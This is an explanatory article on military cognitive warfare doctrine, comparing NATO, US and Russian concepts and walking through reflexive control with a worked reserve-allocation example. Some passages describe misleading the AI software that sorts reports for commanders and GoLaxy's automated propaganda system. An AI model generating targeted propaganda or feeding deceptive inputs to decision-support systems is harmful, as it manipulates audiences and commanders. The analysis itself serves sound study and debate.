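# Cognitive warfare doctrine and the automation of narrative operations in military command

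## What do armed forces mean by cognitive warfare?

Cognitive warfare is a military term for the contest over how people, and the machines they rely on, perceive events, judge them and decide what to do. NATO began to explore it under that name in 2020. Russian military theorists have long written about reflexive control, which means feeding an opponent selected information so that the opponent freely makes the decision the sender wants. The Chinese military uses the term cognitive domain operations for efforts to affect an opponent's perception, will and decisions. Soldiers and scholars disagree about how much the English term covers. Some use it for activities that a unit can plan and carry out, and others for the whole struggle in which those activities take place. The choice affects which office receives the task and the money, and how anyone could tell who is winning.

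### The Salisbury poisoning and five overlapping terms

In March 2018 attackers used Novichok, a Soviet nerve agent, to poison Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and the forensic evidence pointed to Moscow. Russia responded with dozens of explanations at once, including that the agent came from the British laboratory at Porton Down, that the British had staged the attack, and that the Skripals had poisoned themselves. Tanna Krewson, the architect of NATO's cognitive warfare concept, and Peter Clarke, one of the main writers of its strategic communications doctrine, open Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026) with this case. On their reading, it was enough for Moscow if people who heard several of these stories came away thinking the matter "disputed, complicated,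 and probably unknowable", even if they believed none of them.

Each of those stories was propaganda, which Krewson and Clarke treat simply as a way of delivering an idea. Psychological operations (PsyOps) are the military capability for crafting such messages and delivering them to an approved audience. Information operations (Info Ops) are a staff function whose officers choose an effect, in this case doubt about who was guilty, and coordinate everything the force does to produce it. Strategic communications (StratCom) involves deciding whether the force should attempt this at all, and keeping its words, images and actions in line with its aims. These are NATO's terms, so they fit a Russian campaign only by analogy. The British response is a better example of StratCom. London released intelligence that blamed Russia, and almost 30 countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and intelligence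 officers, so the accusation and the penalty carried the same message.

Krewson and Clarke use "cognitive warfare" to mean the contest over whether publics and allied governments would reach a firm judgement about the poisoning, not the methods both governments used in that contest.

Armed forces can use physical attacks as well as messages in the cognitive contest. Krewson and Clarke describe a force that bombards enemy soldiers while leaflets and broadcasts tell them that their commanders have abandoned them. The shelling is meant to make the abandonment feel real, not to take ground. Similarly, destroying a bridge may shake a population's confidence in its government, but they count it as part of the cognitive contest only if the commander destroyed it for that reason, rather than to cut a supply route. Their test is the commander's purpose, which is hard to judge from the damage alone.

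### Where false information enters a headquarters

An audience's information environment is the people, media, networks and content through which it learns about events. A commander relies on a staff to follow it. Staff officers work in separate directorates, such as intelligence, operations and logistics, where they collect reports, draft options and turn the commander's choice into orders. The staff is part of command and control, which means the people, procedures and systems through which a commander learns, decides and gives orders.

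NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* (2023) places the Info Ops staff with other communicators in a strategic communications directorate (J10) and divides the staff's work into analysing, planning, integrating and assessing. The analysis relies on the information environment assessment, a continuous study of audiences, media and narratives (stories that link events to causes, blame and a preferred response). Planners then combine this study with the intelligence picture of the area of operations, so a false belief about what a town's residents think can reach the commander through much the same process as a false report of enemy tanks.

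Military writers usually explain what happens next with the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop of US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A commander observes the situation, orients (works out what the observations mean), decides, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. *Cognitive Warfare* (Rushing, Hersch and Xu, 2026) traces an attack through the four steps in an invented scenario. A task force is supporting the government of "Norland", which is negotiating an agreement to let allied forces use its bases. A hostile power wants the agreement to fail. After a real but ambiguous logistics incident, the task force and its hosts have 72 hours to decide whether to halt convoys, impose curfews, publicly blame anyone, and keep to the ratification timetable.

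At the observe step, the attacker floods the available channels with deceptive and selective reports so that the staff cannot agree on what happened. Even true reports can distort the picture if they leave out other facts. At the orient step, frightening or angry framing pushes the staff towards the worst available interpretation. At the decide step, officers reopen old assumptions and lose time, or become overconfident and blame the wrong party. At the act step, they impose a needless curfew or hold back convoys that should have moved, and the delay itself damages confidence in the officers.

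Rushing and colleagues separate these acute effects, which appear within minutes or days, from chronic ones that build up over weeks to years. If an attacker has spent months teaching Norland's public to distrust official statements, the same 72-hour campaign reaches an audience already more susceptible to it. In this scenario, an assessor could measure decision times in command logs, the number of errors, and the level of trust in official channels. These measures are more useful than counts of views and shares, but a slow decision alone is weak evidence of an attack, because a careful staff also slows down when the facts are unclear.

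Real cases are harder to interpret. Krewson (2025), in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*, discusses the chemical attack of August 2013 in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Russian media, diplomats and automated accounts suggested that the footage might be staged or the attack a false flag. The United States hesitated, dropped its planned strikes on the Syrian government and accepted a deal that Russia had brokered. Krewson presents this as paralysis that Russia intended to cause. The sequence fits the loop, but in the same weeks the British parliament voted against joining the strikes and President Obama faced a reluctant Congress. Memories of the Iraq War influenced both legislatures, so the outcome does not show how much the Russian stories contributed.

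### Three definitions

NATO currently defines cognitive warfare as "the fight for cognitive superiority". *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 research report from NATO's Chief Scientist, explains that this fight consists of deliberate, synchronised military and non-military activities, in peace as well as war, that aim to gain, keep and protect a cognitive advantage. Superiority here means having an advantage, not controlling what anyone believes. Rushing and colleagues model it on air superiority, where one side has enough of an advantage to operate without prohibitive interference while the other side still has aircraft.

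The same report also gives a second description of cognitive warfare as the use of all available knowledge, strategies and tools to affect human behaviour through cognition, with the aim of altering decisions. This description is more useful to researchers because it names a mechanism and a result, so an analyst can at least ask whether an operation worked through perception or judgement, and whether a decision changed. It is still broad, however. The NATO report distinguishes cognitive warfare from PsyOps partly on the grounds that cognitive warfare need not have a specific audience or objective, and those who wage it need not know how behaviour will change. Often they want only to cause confusion while staying below the threshold of armed conflict, the level of violence at which the law of war and the right of self-defence begin to apply.

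A third camp holds that cognitive warfare is an activity, whatever the larger contest is called. *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do*, by 360isr, starts from NATO's 2023 exploratory concept, which defined the term as "activities" that affect attitudes and behaviour by influencing, protecting or disrupting cognition. The essay argues that because US doctrine defines electronic warfare as action, with jamming as one form of it, a psychological operation that disrupts an enemy's decisions is likewise a form of cognitive warfare. This is a reply to Clarke, who had also drawn the comparison with electronic warfare but argued that a radar jammer is a tool used in the contest, not the contest itself. The essay also objects on practical grounds that nobody can assign "the fight itself" to a unit, budget for it or assess its results.

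Clarke replied in the comments beneath the essay that the 2023 wording came from a first circulation, which NATO in effect "extensively rewrote" before its Military Committee endorsed the final version. That version defines cognitive warfare as the fight, not the means of fighting. The reply settles which text is NATO's but does not answer the complaint. NATO's usage is also less consistent than the reply suggests. The Chief Scientist's foreword refers to the alliance's ability to "conduct Cognitive Warfare", which treats it as an activity. Krewson and Clarke call cognitive warfare a battlespace, comparable to land or air, while the Chief Scientist's report notes that NATO does not recognise cognition as an operational domain and treats it as a dimension that cuts across the existing ones. The two sides are closer than they sound, since even the new definition goes on to describe activities,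 and anyone writing a plan or a budget will have to name those activities under either definition.

Congress ordered the Department of War, as the US defence department now calls itself, to define cognitive warfare by 31 March 2026, according to Small Wars Journal. The department had published no definition nearly four months after that deadline, according to another essay in the journal.

### Has the concept been stretched too far?

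In 2024 the political scientists Deppe and Schaal argued that NATO's 2023 text stretches the concept of cognitive warfare to cover so many cases that it no longer separates one thing from another. *Ontological Foundations of Cognitive Warfare* (Korobeynikov, Davydiuk and Mokhor, 2026) summarises their case that the concept has blurred borders with information warfare, foreign information manipulation and hybrid threats, and that researchers cannot easily turn it into something they can observe and test. The problem comes from defining cognitive warfare by its outcomes. If any hostile act that changes attitudes counts, then a rumour campaign, a trade embargo and an air raid may all qualify, and a researcher who wants to count cases has no rule for leaving any out. This matters less to planners, who would rather list one threat too many than miss one. It matters more to lawmakers because, according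 to *Defining Cognitive Warfare*, an article that compares maximalist and minimalist definitions, the ambiguity also hinders coherent political and legal responses.

Krewson and Clarke, without naming Deppe and Schaal, reject classing cognitive warfare as a form of hybrid warfare, the combined use of military, economic, cyber and other pressure, mostly short of open war. They argue that hybrid warfare describes how a state combines its instruments, while cognitive warfare describes what it aims them at. If an attacker uses hackers, proxies and economic pressure to shut down an energy network, the term "hybrid" describes that combination, but not whether the target was the network itself or the public's confidence in a government that could not keep the power on.

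That distinction answers the charge that the new term merely renames the old one, but it helps less with the problem of measurement. The distinction depends on the attacker's intention, which outsiders seldom know, and an attacker may well want both the blackout and the distrust. Clarke's point that NATO rewrote the 2023 text does not help much either, because the newer definition is, if anything, wider.

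Korobeynikov and colleagues accept the criticism and offer another definition, based on what cognitive warfare attacks in a society: shared standards of truth, the ranking of values, group identity, trust in institutions and common expectations of the future. Damage to one can spread to the others, until the society can no longer describe its own situation coherently or respond as a whole. This definition excludes a lot, including a one-off deception of a single commander, which most military writers would want to count as cognitive warfare. It would also be difficult for researchers to apply, since they would have to show that something on this list had weakened and that an attacker, not an ordinary domestic quarrel, had weakened it.

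The word "warfare" is also a problem. In the tradition of the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, war requires organised violence on both sides, so even a hostile campaign of rumours is subversion rather than war. Krewson concedes that the term is "somewhat misleading", because armies alone cannot deal with a contest that takes place mostly in civilian life.

### What is old and what is new

Writers on cognitive warfare agree that attacking an enemy's judgement is an old idea. NATO's Chief Scientist quotes Sun Tzu on confusing the enemy, and *On Cognitive Warfare* (2024) treats cognitive warfare, the changing of an opponent's attitude and will, as the essence of war. The article attributes the renewed interest to cyberspace, social media and advances in cognitive psychology. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads the NATO command responsible for the concept, goes much further in *The Three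 Swords* (2025), calling it a "paradigm shift".

The argument that cognitive warfare is new rests first on speed and reach. A government can put a story before millions of foreigners in minutes, without owning a radio station or crossing a border. Personal data adds precision. The Small Wars Journal essay on the missing American definition distinguishes cognitive warfare from propaganda by its algorithmic profiling of individuals at scale. Krewson imagines a further step, in which an attacker reads heart rate and sleep data from a smartwatch and times a message for when its wearer is tired or upset. She is describing a possible future, not current practice. These are all large changes in the cost and accuracy of something states already did.

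Attacks on machines are more plausibly new in kind. Both Krewson and the Chief Scientist's report include artificial cognition among the possible targets, whereas Rushing and colleagues confine cognitive attacks to human minds. Armies have deceived radar for decades, but a headquarters that lets software sort reports, summarise foreign media or recommend options has handed over part of the observe and orient steps. An opponent who misleads the software can then mislead the commander without addressing any person directly.

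Much of that software now rests on language models. A language model is a neural network trained on very large collections of text to predict the next word or part of a word, then trained further to follow instructions. The same model can translate, classify, summarise and write, so a headquarters can use it both to analyse an information environment and to draft messages for it. The model generates text that is likely but not always true, and it can state errors as fluently as facts. An agentic system connects one or more models to tools such as a search engine, a database or a publishing account. Given a goal, the system plans a step, carries it out and uses the result to plan the next, with little human input.

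Krewson's example of automation in this field is GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to state security agencies. The *New York Times* described leaked documents from the company in 2025. Its "Smart Propaganda System" follows online debates, mines social media profiles and generates propaganda for particular audiences. During Taiwan's 2024 elections, the system recommended narratives meant to weaken the governing Democratic Progressive Party. The company claims it can track more than 180,000 accounts on the platform X in Hong Kong and has built profiles of over 2,000 American political figures. These are the company's own figures, and they measure data collection rather than influence on opinion. Krewson acknowledges that not all of the operations were decisive.

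## What do NATO and United States doctrine say?

NATO has a concept of cognitive warfare but no separate doctrine for it. A concept describes how the alliance may have to fight in future and guides research, exercises and the development of new capabilities. Doctrine sets out how a headquarters works now. Officers who want to influence an audience therefore use the existing doctrine for strategic communications, information operations and psychological operations. The United States also has military doctrine on the use of information, but by September 2026 its government had not published the definition of cognitive warfare that Congress ordered.

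### From concepts to staff procedure

The NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept of 2021 looks about 20 years ahead and names five priorities for development: cognitive superiority, resilience, the projection of power and influence, command across the operational domains, and integrated defence in all of them. As the Chief Scientist's report summarises it, cognitive superiority means understanding the surroundings and potential adversaries well enough that commanders can anticipate, think, decide and act. This is a fairly modest aim, and much of it is good intelligence work. The Cognitive Warfare Concept of 2025 is much more ambitious, making cognitive superiority the goal of a fight that includes non-military activities and continues in peacetime.

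NATO puts its policy into practice through two joint publications, AJP-10 on StratCom and AJP-10.1 on Info Ops. The Info Ops volume was AJP-3.10, part of the series on conducting operations, until NATO moved it under StratCom in January 2023. NATO has recently moved its PsyOps doctrine there too. Krewson and Clarke see a risk that officers who encounter cognitive warfare only in the StratCom series may conclude that it is a contest of messages and forget about troop movements, blackouts and destroyed bridges.

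AJP-10.1 is NATO's Info Ops doctrine. Member governments approved it through a board of the Military Committee, NATO's senior military body, and recorded their agreement in a standardisation document. NATO expects its commanders and their staffs to work from the doctrine, using their judgement. National forces have more freedom. The United States, for example, uses a reservation at the front of the document to direct its personnel to follow American joint doctrine wherever the two differ.

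The Cognitive Warfare Concept does not bind staffs or give commanders authority to send messages or choose audiences, so its influence is indirect. The Military Committee commissioned it to improve the alliance's knowledge of emerging threats. Allied Command Transformation, which prepares NATO for future wars, developed it with help from a research team from seven allied nations. Admiral Vandier, who leads that command, wants to put the Concept into practice through the exercises that NATO's Joint Warfare Centre runs for senior headquarters. Krewson and Clarke report that the new PsyOps doctrine is the first publication in the StratCom series to cite the Concept by name, and that the move met resistance. The citation gives future doctrine writers something to build on, though it does not change anyone's duties.

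### Who does what, and which audiences they may address

Officers in the J10, the StratCom directorate, turn political and military guidance from above into instructions for the force, including an annex to the operation order. Their Info Ops colleagues work across the headquarters. Their main forum is the information activities working group, a regular meeting where staff coordinate the other branches' plans.

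Suppose a commander needs civilian drivers to keep off a road that military convoys use. Info Ops analysts find out who drives there, why, and whom those people believe. NATO's doctrine includes a behaviour model based on capability, opportunity and motivation, so the analysts ask whether the drivers know another route, whether it is open, and whether they want to take it. If the only other route crosses a bridge that is down, a broadcast will achieve nothing, and the working group should ask engineers to repair the bridge. If drivers have not heard about the convoys, PsyOps specialists can prepare a message. Public affairs officers answer journalists' questions about the message and must do so truthfully. Afterwards, the Info Ops staff check whether the traffic has changed, because the doctrine directs them to track behaviour as well as opinion.

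Planners sort audiences into three groups. A public is aware of events that bear on the mission, a stakeholder can affect the outcome or will be affected by it, and an actor is already affecting it. These groups are for analysis, and permission to influence an audience comes from the North Atlantic Council. Representatives of all the member governments decide there by consensus, so any one government can block approval of an audience. Under NATO's definition, Info Ops staff may seek effects on actual or potential adversaries and on any other party the council has approved. PsyOps specialists may address only approved audiences. The law sets further limits on influencing civilians.

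This limits what the Concept can mean in practice. The Chief Scientist's report allows for cognitive warfare without a specific audience or objective. That may suit a hostile power that only wants confusion, but a NATO staff could not get such an operation through its own approval process.

### A defensive research programme with an offensive foreword

The Chief Scientist advises NATO's leaders on research, and the 2025 report reviews what the alliance's Science and Technology Organization has studied. The programme has 20 research activities and involves more than 200 experts from 26 allied and partner nations. Eleven of the activities had finished by April 2025. NATO has cleared only six of the 20 for public release, so outsiders cannot judge most of the work.

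The research team that helped with the Concept also produced the "House Model", which sets out what NATO needs to know. Its three pillars are the sciences of the brain, of individual behaviour, and of society and culture. Four bars run across them: how people make sense of events, what effects an attacker wants, which methods the attacker uses, and which technologies help. Law and ethics form the base. The model is a research agenda and does not predict which attacks will succeed.

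From this work the Chief Scientist's report derives three functions:

- **Degrade:** reduce an adversary's ability to influence and change allied behaviour.
- **Improve:** raise human and technological cognition above its present level, for example by helping staff to process large amounts of information quickly and accurately.
- **Withstand:** keep performing under a cognitive attack, and recover afterwards.

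The report states that its studies take "a purely defensive posture". In the foreword, however, Chief Scientist Steen Søndergaard calls for investment in NATO's ability to "defend against and conduct Cognitive Warfare", and lists manipulating adversary behaviour among the reasons to study human thinking. Read narrowly, the two statements are compatible, since the defensive posture applies only to the studies, while Søndergaard is describing what the alliance may need. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent NATO's official position, so the foreword does not commit anyone to an offensive policy.

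Defensive knowledge is hard to separate from offensive knowledge. A study of how fear distorts a soldier's judgement is useful both to an instructor who wants to protect soldiers and to a planner who wants to frighten them. The researchers acknowledge this when they explain that the House Model works from the defender's side or the attacker's. The word "degrade" is similarly ambiguous, because a government could weaken an influence network by publicly exposing its fake accounts or by disrupting the organisation that runs them. One active project is titled "NATO Full Spectrum Cognitive Warfare", and another, at an earlier stage, concerns how hostile states control information at home. Titles are weak evidence of intent, but the word "defensive" is a poor guide to what NATO could do with the results.

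The programme also covers automation. One project ranges from monitoring to AI-based assistance, and another, now complete, examined meaningful human control in information warfare. Separately, NATO is building tools to monitor narratives.

### A shield at home and a sword abroad

In September 2026 Krewson and Clarke published their proposal, *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword*. It is not NATO policy, but it carries some weight because they helped write the Concept and the StratCom doctrine. They argue that allied officers read that doctrine as an instruction to answer hostile stories, which leaves the opponent to choose the subject and the timing. They blame the readers more than the text, and AJP-10.1 supports this view, since it applies Info Ops in peace as well as in crisis and war and allows the alliance to contest a competitor's activity below the threshold of armed conflict.

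As evidence, Krewson and Clarke compare Britain's responses to two poisonings. In 2006 Alexander Litvinenko, a Russian exile, was murdered in London with radioactive polonium. Britain had most of the intelligence but took nearly a decade to release it, and no coalition formed. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Britain released its intelligence within weeks and allies expelled Russian diplomats. Krewson and Clarke attribute the different outcome to Britain's change of posture. Speed probably helped, but by 2018 Russia had annexed Crimea and many of the same governments had imposed sanctions on it, so they needed less persuading than they would have in 2006.

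The "shield", the defence of a country's own public debate, would stay national and under civilian leadership. The proposal's reasoning is that a military that polices what its own citizens believe has already given up the values it defends. Armed forces could help under publicly accountable rules. The alliance would lead the "sword", the effort directed at adversaries, through its military structures. The proposal's term for this effort is "narrative offence", which means choosing when and where to put true and damaging information in front of an opponent's audience, rather than waiting to rebut the opponent's story.

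Krewson and Clarke borrow their reasoning from cyber persistence theory, which holds that when opponents are in constant contact, a side that only responds permanently gives up the initiative. They argue that commanders would need standing authority in peacetime to act quickly enough, within limits the North Atlantic Council had set in advance. They compare this with air policing over the Baltic states, where the council does not meet to approve each interception.

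The comparison with air interception is weaker than it looks. An interception happens in a known place, and the pilot has a short list of permitted actions. A post written for Russian speakers in Russia can reach Russian speakers in Latvia within seconds, where the shield is supposed to apply and the alliance's military is supposed to stay out. Krewson made the same point in 2025, writing that "Information has no borders". The proposed doctrine would point the offensive boundary outward by design, which would define the force's intended audience but would not control who reads the message.

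They also want to change how headquarters work. Info Ops would have clearer authority to direct any activity whose main purpose is cognitive, including the use of munitions. Cyber staff would handle operations against machines, and Info Ops would handle those that use the same networks to reach people. Members would fund a career field with shared training in psychology and culture. They write that nations often give senior StratCom posts to officers with no background in psychology or the information environment, and have not filled most of the StratCom capabilities agreed in NATO's defence planning. Clarke co-founded an academy that teaches StratCom and so has an interest in the call for more training, though the shortfall would exist anyway.

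### Do the answers to the objections hold?

Krewson and Clarke address five objections. The first is that cognitive warfare is only hybrid warfare renamed. They reply by distinguishing means from targets, which justifies a separate term. The other four objections concern the policy itself.

They concede that scholars are divided on escalation but argue that NATO need not wait for an answer, because teaching people to recognise manipulation and disclosing what adversaries are doing are among the least provocative things a state can do. That is plausible for those two activities, but they also propose making authoritarian governments, which they call "more brittle than they appear", spend their limited resources on policing their own information. A government that fears for its survival may not see this as mild, even if everything NATO says is true.

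The paper argues that democracies would not come to resemble the states they oppose, because those states manipulate people covertly, whereas NATO would tell the truth openly under its own name. This is the paper's best argument, and the rule would prohibit a great deal, including networks of fake accounts posing as local citizens. But it bars NATO from pretending to be someone else only when addressing "audiences entitled to our name", and the paper does not specify who lacks that entitlement. Limiting deception to military opponents, as the paper does, helps, though soldiers and civilians read many of the same channels.

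The ethical argument begins with the question of why governments find it easier to authorise a lethal strike on members of a population than a social media post addressed to that population. A true message is plainly better than a strike if it could prevent one. But most of the proposed activity would take place in peacetime, when nobody is choosing between the two, so the fair comparison is with ordinary diplomacy or doing nothing. The argument also relies on Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the right to seek, receive and impart information across frontiers. This supports a Russian citizen's right to read foreign news, but it is less clear that it gives a military alliance the right to run a campaign.

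The last objection is that none of this works. The paper acknowledges that there is little evidence that influence operations work, and that releasing intelligence before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine did not stop the invasion. It therefore aims to make the adversary's job harder and more expensive rather than to achieve mass persuasion. This is sensible, but the lower goal needs evidence too. The paper gives no estimate of what Russia or China has had to divert in response to Western disclosures. Its main evidence is that Russian campaigns keep NATO and the European Union busy, but a government with tight control over its media might need fewer resources to block a story than democracies need to answer one.

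The case for faster disclosure under NATO's own name is fairly strong. It is much stronger than the case for a standing offensive, which depends on harm to the adversary that nobody has measured and on keeping audiences separate when online messages spread easily between them.

### American doctrine and the missing definition

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued *Information in Joint Operations* (JP 3-04) in 2022. This doctrine treats information as a joint function, like intelligence, fires and logistics, so every commander has to plan for it and cannot leave it to a specialist cell. Commanders have to understand how information affects an operation, support decisions made by people and machines, and use information to influence how others behave. Military information support operations (MISO), the American name for PsyOps, are one of the capabilities they can use.

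Under a Department of Defense directive, the four-star officers who lead the combatant commands are the principal authorities for information operations. A proposed amendment before the House Armed Services Committee in June 2026 described this as a bottleneck because messages can become outdated while they wait for a busy commander's approval. Its sponsor, Joe Wilson of South Carolina, wanted a study of whether colonels and Navy captains could approve tactical operations within a strategy set by their superiors. Krewson and Clarke want something similar from the North Atlantic Council. Faster approval leaves less time to notice mistakes, which matters more if software writes the drafts, as Special Operations Command envisages in its plans for AI agents.

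The defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to define cognitive warfare, relate it to existing doctrine, identify the responsible organisations, and assess the value of narrative intelligence, meaning intelligence about the story an adversary is trying to build. A congressional committee had complained that the Pentagon often conflates cognitive warfare with information operations, cyberwarfare and influence operations. In an essay for Small Wars Journal, Charles Cleveland, Daniel Brookes and David Maxwell urged the Pentagon to adapt NATO's definition and three functions and to name a lead office. Cleveland chairs the National Center for Narrative Intelligence and Brookes directs it, so both have an interest in the outcome of the narrative intelligence assessment.

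The March deadline passed without a public definition. *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data*, published in Small Wars Journal on 9 September 2026, describes the United States as still waiting for one. Robert Green, its author, writes that by early June the debate had turned to whether the term describes anything new, and that some people thought the idea had no chance in the Pentagon. The 2026 National Defense Strategy did not provide a definition either. A classified or internal definition may exist, but it would do little for allies or the public debate.

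Green wants the definition of cognitive warfare to name the profiling of personal data as the mechanism. That would assign much of the work to bodies that protect data, including those that review foreign investment and enforce children's privacy rules. It would also exclude the stories Russia told about Salisbury, which went to everyone at once and didn't require profiling. NATO's own experts use that case to explain the term, so Green's definition is probably too narrow.

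### The proposals for 2027

Without waiting for the Pentagon, members of Congress included an amendment from Trent Kelly of Mississippi in the House committee's package of 3 June 2026. It would change the legal list of special operations activities by replacing "Military information support operations" with "Psychological and cognitive warfare". This would make cognitive warfare an activity of a particular force, which is the usage NATO's Concept rejects. It would also replace a phrase describing a support task with the word "warfare", without defining it.

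Wilson offered a separate amendment that would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days after the bill became law to decide whether to designate information as a domain of warfare, like land or cyberspace. If the Secretary did so, the department would have to revise its doctrine, treat information as essential in planning and budgets, and strengthen the relevant careers and training. The United States would then differ from NATO, whose five operational domains do not include information or cognition.

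Neither amendment had become law when the House passed its defence bill on 22 July. The June package lists both as proposals and records no vote, and the passage of the whole bill does not show that either was included. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) instead has one section on developing a cognitive warfare strategy and another requiring a report on cognitive warfare and emerging technology. If it became law before the overdue definition appeared, officials would be writing a strategy for something their department had not publicly defined.

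Both bills ran into disputes that had little to do with cognitive warfare. On 14 July a Senate vote to move towards debating its version failed, 50 to 46, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The House passed its version eight days later, 216 to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats opposed the bill because of the war in Iran, and that House Republicans had arranged to attach a voter identification measure that Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass.

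## What does Russian doctrine say?

Since 2000, Russia has published official views on the struggle over information, which it calls "information confrontation". The information-technical side of this struggle covers computers, networks, communications and electronic warfare, and the information-psychological side covers what soldiers, leaders and publics believe. Russian officials treat the two as one security problem, so the same text may discuss both computer attacks and patriotic education.

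Western accounts of Russian thinking also rely heavily on two ideas from outside official doctrine. Reflexive control is a theory that Soviet researchers developed from the 1960s, and "mental war" is a phrase that an adviser to the defence minister made popular in 2021.

### The official texts from 2000 to 2026

Kamusella (2026), in *The Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation*, traces Russia's first information security doctrine partly to the Chechen war of 1994 to 1996. Independent and foreign reporters exposed Russian military failures and civilian deaths, and many Russian officials concluded that the state had lost the "information war" despite its far greater firepower. Vladimir Putin approved the *Information Security Doctrine of the Russian Federation* in September 2000, during the second Chechen war. Its defence section separates "informational and technical influences",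 such as electronic attacks and break-ins to computer networks, from subversion by foreign special services through "informational and psychological influence". In the doctrine, the government also promised a free press and a ban on censorship, and listed excessive limits on access to information among the threats to Russia. Later governments remained worried about foreign influence but dropped the promise, and Kamusella describes blocking, throttling and wartime censorship laws.

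In 2011 the Defence Ministry defined information war more fully in *Conceptual Views Regarding the Activities of the Armed Forces*, as a confrontation in which states try to damage each other's information systems, undermine each other's political, economic and social order, and influence the population on a mass scale to destabilise society. The definition also covers forcing the opposing government to make decisions that suit the attacking state. The ministry expected commanders at every level to plan intelligence, deception, electronic warfare, communications and their own information work as a single system. Giles (2012), in *Russia's Public Stance on Cyber/Information Warfare*, called the ministry's document a "proto-doctrine".

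The same paper commits the armed forces to respect other states' sovereignty, stay out of their internal affairs and obey the law of war. In peacetime they need the president's decision to act in the information space, and the upper house of parliament must also agree to any action outside Russia. In 2018 American prosecutors charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers with stealing Democratic Party emails and leaking them during the 2016 presidential election. If the charges are right, the promise of non-interference did not restrain the officers or whoever gave them their orders.

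The Russian government's *Military Doctrine of the Russian Federation* (2014) lists, among the features of current conflicts, the combination of military force with political, economic and informational measures and with the "protest potential of the population". The list comes shortly after warnings that foreigners may overthrow friendly governments and turn young Russians against their country's military traditions. The passage describes what the government believed others did, though Western readers often quote it and tend to read it as a Russian plan. However, a later paragraph calls for the state to build up its own means of "information warfare", the English translation of the Russian term for information confrontation.

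The *Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation* (2016) replaced the 2000 version. It calls for better "forces and means of information confrontation" in the armed forces but does not define the term. It also covers attacks on critical infrastructure, dependence on foreign software, and foreign pressure on "traditional spiritual and moral values". Pynnöniemi, of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, found that it portrays Russia as a besieged fortress, as earlier strategic documents had. The doctrine's defensive wording leaves out part of Russian policy. Kamusella points out that Russia's foreign policy concept of the same year called for effective means of influencing public opinion abroad.

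Russia's Security Council is now drafting a new edition of the 2016 doctrine. According to the Robert Lansing Institute's *Russia's digital sovereignty doctrine*, Dmitry Gribkov, an aide to the council's secretary, told a conference in early 2026 that Western companies' mobile devices, email services and satellite internet were instruments of destructive influence on Russia. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The kremlin Is Preparing a New Doctrine of Digital Control* (2026) predicts wider state oversight of artificial intelligence as well. The agency is not a neutral source, but its prediction is consistent with a law of July 2026 that creates legal categories for "sovereign" and "national" AI models. Kamusella's survey, current to 21 August 2026, still treats the 2016 text as the formal doctrine.

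Kamusella also warns against reading too much into any of these documents. The 2016 doctrine is by its own definition a system of official views, which later laws and agency programmes turn into duties. If an influence campaign fits a paragraph of the doctrine, that does not show that anyone ordered it because of the doctrine.

### Reflexive control step by step

None of these official texts mentions reflexive control, a theory the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Lefebvre developed in the 1960s. The 2011 definition comes close, because it includes forcing a state to make decisions in its opponent's interests. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004) is the standard English account of the theory.

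The sender first chooses the decision that the opponent should reach, and keeps that goal secret. The sender then models the opponent, especially what Soviet writers called the opponent's "filter", the stable set of concepts, knowledge and experience that a commander uses to separate useful reports from useless ones and true from false. The sender looks for the weak point in the filter and prepares information that will pass through it and change the opponent's decision. Lefebvre wrote in a 1984 monograph, quoted by the American military news site SOFREP, that it is sometimes necessary to send an adversary true information.

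Suppose a defender has one reserve force and must send it north or south. The defender loses 8 if the enemy attacks an undefended north and 4 if it attacks an undefended south. Assume a reinforced sector loses nothing. Let *p* be the defender's estimate of the chance that the attack will come in the north.

Reinforcing the south leaves the north open, so the expected loss is 8*p*. Reinforcing the north leaves the south open, with an expected loss of 4(1 − *p*). The defender should reinforce the north when 8*p* is greater than 4(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above one third.

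| Believed chance of a northern attack | Expected loss if the north is reinforced | Expected loss if the south is reinforced | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | South |
| 1/3 | 2.67 | 2.67 | Either |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 | North |

An attacker who plans to strike in the south therefore wants to raise the defender's estimated probability of a northern attack from 0.2 to 0.4. The defender then sends the reserve north and loses 4 instead of nothing. At 0.4 the defender still thinks a southern attack is more likely, but moves the reserve because losing the north would hurt twice as much. The attacker can exploit the defender's priorities this way without making the false story convincing.

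By the same arithmetic, the attacker must know how much the defender values each sector. If the defender valued the two equally, the threshold would be one half, and a belief of 0.4 would not change the decision. The size of a change in belief is also a poor guide to success. Moving the defender from 0.32 to 0.35 reverses the decision, while the much larger move from 0.4 to 0.9 has no effect on it.

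Suspicion makes the attacker's job much harder. To raise a careful defender's probability of a northern attack from 0.2 to 0.4, a report must seem about 2.7 times as likely if the attack is coming in the north as if it is coming in the south. (The odds rise from 1/4 to 2/3, a factor of 8/3.) A defender who thinks an enemy heading south would plant such a report may put that ratio at 1. The report then has no effect, even if the defender cannot prove it false.

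Soviet and Russian theorists describe this mutual guessing in "degrees of reflex". A side that ignores its opponent's thinking has degree zero. A side that models its opponent, but assumes the opponent is not modelling it in return, has degree one. A side that models its opponent and allows for the opponent's modelling of it has degree two. Thomas reports that the theorists believe the side with the higher degree has the better chance of winning, and that a side's degree depends on its analytical skill, experience and knowledge of the enemy.

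Soviet Major General M. D. Ionov, who began writing about the theory in the 1970s, grouped its methods into four categories: applying pressure through force or threats, giving false information about the situation, interfering with the enemy's decision procedure, and changing the time available to decide. He included publishing a deliberately distorted doctrine in the third category, which is a good reason not to base an account of Russian intentions on published doctrine alone.

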